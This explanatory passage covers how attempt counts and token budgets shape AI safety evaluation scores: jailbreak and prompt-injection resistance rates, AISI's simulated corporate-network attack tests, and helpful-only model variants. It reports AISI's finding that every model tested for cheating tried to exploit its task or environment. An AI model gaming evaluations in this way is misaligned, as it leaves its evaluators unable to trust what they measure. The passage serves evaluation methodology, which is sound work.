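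Developers already use a score of this type to measure resistance to misuse. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the results for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. With n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

A small change in the average rate can make a large difference over repeated attempts. For prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect an agent, the same card reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If the attacks were independent, a model would withstand 100 in a row 2% of the time at the old rate and 81% at the new one. Real attacks differ in strength, and an attacker can adapt after each failure, so evaluators have to measure resistance over actual sequences of attempts.

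### Attempt budgets in tests for dangerous capabilities

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score can falsely reassure, because a capable model may score low by chance when it gets few attempts. In 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

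Three successes show that the model can carry out the whole attack under these conditions, but they don't measure its reliability well. The exact binomial 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. When AISI tested a newer version, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time.

The uncertainty matters more when a model fails. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. AISI therefore also counts how many steps a model completes in each attempt, which can show progress before the first full success. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

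The right score depends on whether an attacker can keep trying after a failure. Someone who can try repeatedly without being noticed has a chance of success closer to pass@k. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would work at least once 83% of the time. If the first failure alerts the defenders, pass@1 is more relevant. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is closer to the case where an attacker can keep trying. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

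Rare successes can also be an early warning of a capability, because further training may make them common. Yang found 27 competition problems that ProRL's base model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL solved 56% of them at least once, and its typical success rate on those was seven times the base model's. It never solved the rest. A single success is therefore a reason to monitor a capability, but a poor basis for predicting how reliable the next version will be.

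Even if a model fails at large k, a later version could succeed. By practising on single steps, Wang and colleagues' models learned to solve multi-step problems that they had failed 128 times, and a model could get better at a long attack in the same way. Developers who want a margin of safety would need to test the component skills as well as the whole task, and test again after further training.

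The token limit on each attempt can hide a capability too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens, so any number of attempts limited to 10 million would probably all have failed. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a human about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million let them reach the same rate on tasks of about 14 hours. If the success rate is still rising with more tokens when the limit is reached, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that further compute no longer helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau on its cyber ranges at any amount of compute tested.

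Some failures and successes don't reflect a model's ability. A model may refuse a harmful task that it could perform, so repeated attempts would measure its safeguards rather than its ability. For this reason, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards in a test of online influence campaigns. That version still fell well short of running a campaign by itself. A model may also succeed by cheating. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to exploit a task or its environment, so evaluators should check how a model achieved a rare success before counting it.

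Published results vary in how clearly they state their budgets. AISI gives the number of runs and the token limit for each group of models in its charts, and these differ between models. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 had five. The shaded area around each line spans the best and worst runs and tends to widen with more runs, so comparing widths is not a fair way to compare the models' consistency. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 ranks the model's hacking ability above Opus 4.8's and below Mythos 5's without giving the number of attempts.

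Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates, such as 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding and exploiting software flaws. To judge that gap, a reader needs the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. Astra also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. To judge how much progress that shows, a reader needs to know how many attempts the earlier models had and how long each attempt could run.
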